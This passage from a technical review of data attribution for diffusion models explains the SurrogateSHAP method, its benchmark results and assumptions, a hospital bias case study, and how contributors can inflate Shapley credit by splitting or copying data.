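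Removal tests don't depend on adding scores. When Lin and colleagues removed the 40% of classes with the highest Shapley values, the Inception Score fell by 23.2%, compared with 17.3% when they removed the classes that leave-one-out ranked highest. The diversity of the faces fell by 7.8%. For the paintings, Shapley values had a large lead in LDS but only a small one in the removal test. The aesthetic rating fell by 1.9%, compared with 1.3% when the artists with the highest aesthetic scores were removed.

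### SurrogateSHAP

Lu and colleagues avoid training on subsets altogether. Their method, SurrogateSHAP, requires a generator whose prompts name the contributors, such as "a Post-Impressionist painting by" followed by the artist's name. To imitate a model trained only on the artists in $S$, it takes the existing model and prompts it only with those artists' names, in proportion to how often they occur in the training data:

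$$\hat v(S) = F\Big(\sum_{y\in Y_S}\pi_S(y)\,p_\theta(x\mid y)\Big)$$

Here $Y_S$ is the set of prompts that belong to $S$, $\pi_S(y)$ is the share of prompt $y$ among them, $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of images the full model generates for $y$, and $F$ is the property.

For example, suppose three artists have 2, 20 and 78 paintings, and pictures generated with their names have average ratings of 7, 6 and 4.7. The estimate for a model trained on the first two artists is $(2\cdot 7 + 20\cdot 6)/22 = 6.09$. For the last two, it is $(20\cdot 6 + 78\cdot 4.7)/98 = 4.97$.

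SurrogateSHAP then goes through three steps:

1. Sample several hundred subsets, with the same probabilities as in the regression, and compute $\hat v(S)$ for each.
2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict $\hat v(S)$ from the list of contributors in $S$. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is artist 17 included?", so the effect of one artist can depend on whether another is present.
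3. Calculate the Shapley values of the trees. An existing algorithm, TreeSHAP, does this exactly without going through all subsets.

Lu and colleagues compared the trees with linear regression on artificial problems with ten contributors and strong interactions. With 512 samples, the relative error was 0.010 for the trees and 0.085 for the regression. When the effects were purely additive, the regression was essentially exact and did better than the trees. Ten contributors have only 1,024 subsets, so 512 samples cover up to half of them. With 258 artists, 700 samples cover almost none of the subsets, so the trees have to generalise.

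SurrogateSHAP took 11 minutes to evaluate one subset on CIFAR-20, compared with 234 for retraining and 27 for sparsified fine-tuning. For the paintings, the times were 11, 129 and 14 minutes, and for the fashion photographs 35, 105 and 54. With 600 to 800 subsets per experiment, SurrogateSHAP still needs 4 to 20 days of GPU time if each subset occupies one GPU. Much of this seems avoidable, because the images for a given name come from the same model in every subset, so one could generate them once per contributor and reuse them.

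### Results on the same baselines

The table gives the LDS, in percent, with half the contributors kept.

| Method | Inception Score | FID | Aesthetic rating | Fashion diversity | Fashion perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 48.3 | 34.8 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −1.5 |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 40.0 | −14.1 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 79.7 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 42.6 |

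The paper's running text gives 44.14% for the aesthetic rating instead of 39.0%, but SurrogateSHAP leads on all five properties with either figure. With three quarters of the classes kept, leave-one-out did better on FID, at 34.3% against 23.6%.

Sparsified fine-tuning did much worse than in 2025, and leave-one-out beat it on both CIFAR-20 properties. Heavier pruning may be one reason, since Lu and colleagues cut the CIFAR-20 model from 10.4 to 3.0 million parameters, keeping 29% of the weights compared with 55% in 2025. The method's accuracy evidently depends on such choices, which are hard to check without retrained models.

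SurrogateSHAP also did better in the removal test on the paintings. Removing the top 20% of artists lowered the average rating by 7.7%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it by 3.6%. Averaged over removals of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, the difference between top and bottom was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the average aesthetic score. On CIFAR-20, with eight classes removed, the difference in Inception Score was 31 points for SurrogateSHAP and 20 for leave-one-out.

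### What the proxy assumes

SurrogateSHAP assumes that removing one contributor barely changes how the model renders the others. Lu and colleagues checked this by comparing $\hat v(S)$ with the outputs of models trained on 100 subsets. On CIFAR-20, the Spearman correlation was 0.98 for FID and 0.94 for the Inception Score. It was 0.59 for the paintings and 0.44 and 0.50 for the two fashion properties. Noise in training accounts for some of the disagreement. For the paintings, two training runs on the same subset differed by 8% of the property's range, and the proxy differed from training by 12%. For fashion diversity and perceptual distance, the two runs differed by 12% and the proxy differed from training by 27%, so most of that error comes from the proxy.

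Under this assumption, the proxy also gives an artist no credit for teaching the model something about light that improves pictures in every other artist's name, whereas influence functions and TRAK are meant to measure this kind of effect.

The tests are unlikely to expose the omission, because Lu and colleagues also have a model retrained on $S$ generate pictures only for the names in $S$. Part of the difference between two subsets therefore comes from the choice of prompts, which the proxy reproduces exactly, and the rest comes from what the models learned. For an average rating, the proxy is the average over the included artists, weighted by their numbers of paintings. In effect, SurrogateSHAP replaces the aesthetic score of an artist's own paintings with the score of pictures generated in the artist's name, and it accounts for how many paintings each artist supplied. This may explain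 much of its lead over the aesthetic score.

One could separate the two effects by retraining without an artist and comparing only pictures prompted with the other names, before and after. Neither team reports such a test.

Lu and colleagues recommend the method for contributors whose prompts don't overlap. It needs names in the prompts, which rules out many real cases. Captions collected from the web often don't mention who made a picture, and a user can ask for "a lighthouse at dusk" without naming anyone.

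### The hospital case

Lu and colleagues also used SurrogateSHAP to find the source of a fault. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 close-up photographs of skin from ten hospitals, with captions naming the hospital. One classifier estimated the patient's sex from each generated image, and another estimated whether the image showed melanoma, a skin cancer. The two estimates should be nearly unrelated, but their Spearman correlation was 0.21. They treated this correlation as the property to attribute and the hospitals as the contributors, and evaluated 100 subsets of hospitals.

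Hospital 7 had the highest value. Many of its photographs showed body hair, which is more common in male patients, and dark pigmentation, which is associated with melanoma. After Lu and colleagues removed its images and retrained, the correlation fell to 0.0005. Removing Hospital 10, which a simpler approach would select because its own records had the strongest correlation between sex and melanoma, lowered the correlation only to 0.11.

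The example suits the method well because the captions name every contributor and retraining can confirm the answer. But the evidence is weaker than it appears. Lu and colleagues generated 256 images per subset, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.06, and they don't report repeating the retraining. The p-value of 0.00039 reported for the correlation of 0.0005 must be a mistake, since a correlation that small would need about 50 million images to reach that p-value. They also don't compare the result with leave-one-out, which would have required retraining only ten models. If the prompts no longer included Hospital 7's name after retraining, that change would also explain part of the drop.

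### Splitting and copying

Both methods treat each contributor as one indivisible player, so a contributor can increase their total credit by dividing a collection among several accounts. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the shell company attack.

Suppose two artists supply two paintings each, and the output depends only on the number of paintings. It is 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 for zero to four paintings. The artists are interchangeable, so each gets a Shapley value of 7.5. Now the second artist registers each painting under a separate account. The first artist adds 12 when arriving before both accounts, $14-8=6$ when arriving between them, and $15-12=3$ when arriving after both. The average is 7, which leaves 8 for the two accounts. Splitting the account therefore shifts 0.5 from the first artist to the second, although the paintings are the same.

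Diminishing returns alone don't cause this. In the example, the successive gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so they shrink by 4, then 2, then 1. If they shrank by the same amount each time, as with 7, 5, 3 and 1, each artist would get 8 with or without the split. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if each drop in the gain is smaller than the one before, as in the first example. If $g_s$ is the expected gain in output from the $s$-th image, the condition is

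$$g_s - g_{s+1} > g_{s+1} - g_{s+2}$$

The proof assumes that everyone's images come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues argue that the condition is realistic because learning tends to level off as more data of the same kind is added. Nobody has checked whether the condition holds for the diversity or aesthetic quality of generated images.

They demonstrated the attack on Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. The output function was the average log-likelihood of 20 generated logos for one brand. When they divided the Google and Sprite logos into groups of 20 and 10, both brands' total shares rose substantially. For images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite then got larger shares than Vodafone itself.

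To fix this, Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for every image and add up the values of each contributor's images. In the example, every painting gets 3.75, so the second artist gets 7.5 however many accounts there are. They prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of the four fairness conditions and keeps a group's value unchanged when others regroup their data.

With Shapley values, per-image scores can again be summed, without the problem that duplicates cause for leave-one-out scores. Two copies of a painting have Shapley values of 0.5 each, so an artist who owns both gets the full credit of 1. However, the sum is a share of the total gain and need not equal the effect of removing the artist.

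It also requires models trained on subsets of images instead of subsets of contributors. Lee and colleagues developed a faster algorithm that estimates a group's total directly, but it still evaluates at least two models for nearly every possible subset size. The logo experiment had 120 images, but for 5,000 paintings the algorithm would need about 10,000 models, ten times as many as Lin and colleagues used for the 258 artists.

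Neither version protects against copying. Equal credit for duplicates is reasonable if two artists produced similar work independently, but not if one copied the other. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data seller who duplicates an entire dataset and gets half of its value. Lee and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates before calculating the values, but call this ad hoc and leave the general problem open. Deleting duplicates also requires knowing which copy came first, and a slightly altered copy may escape detection.
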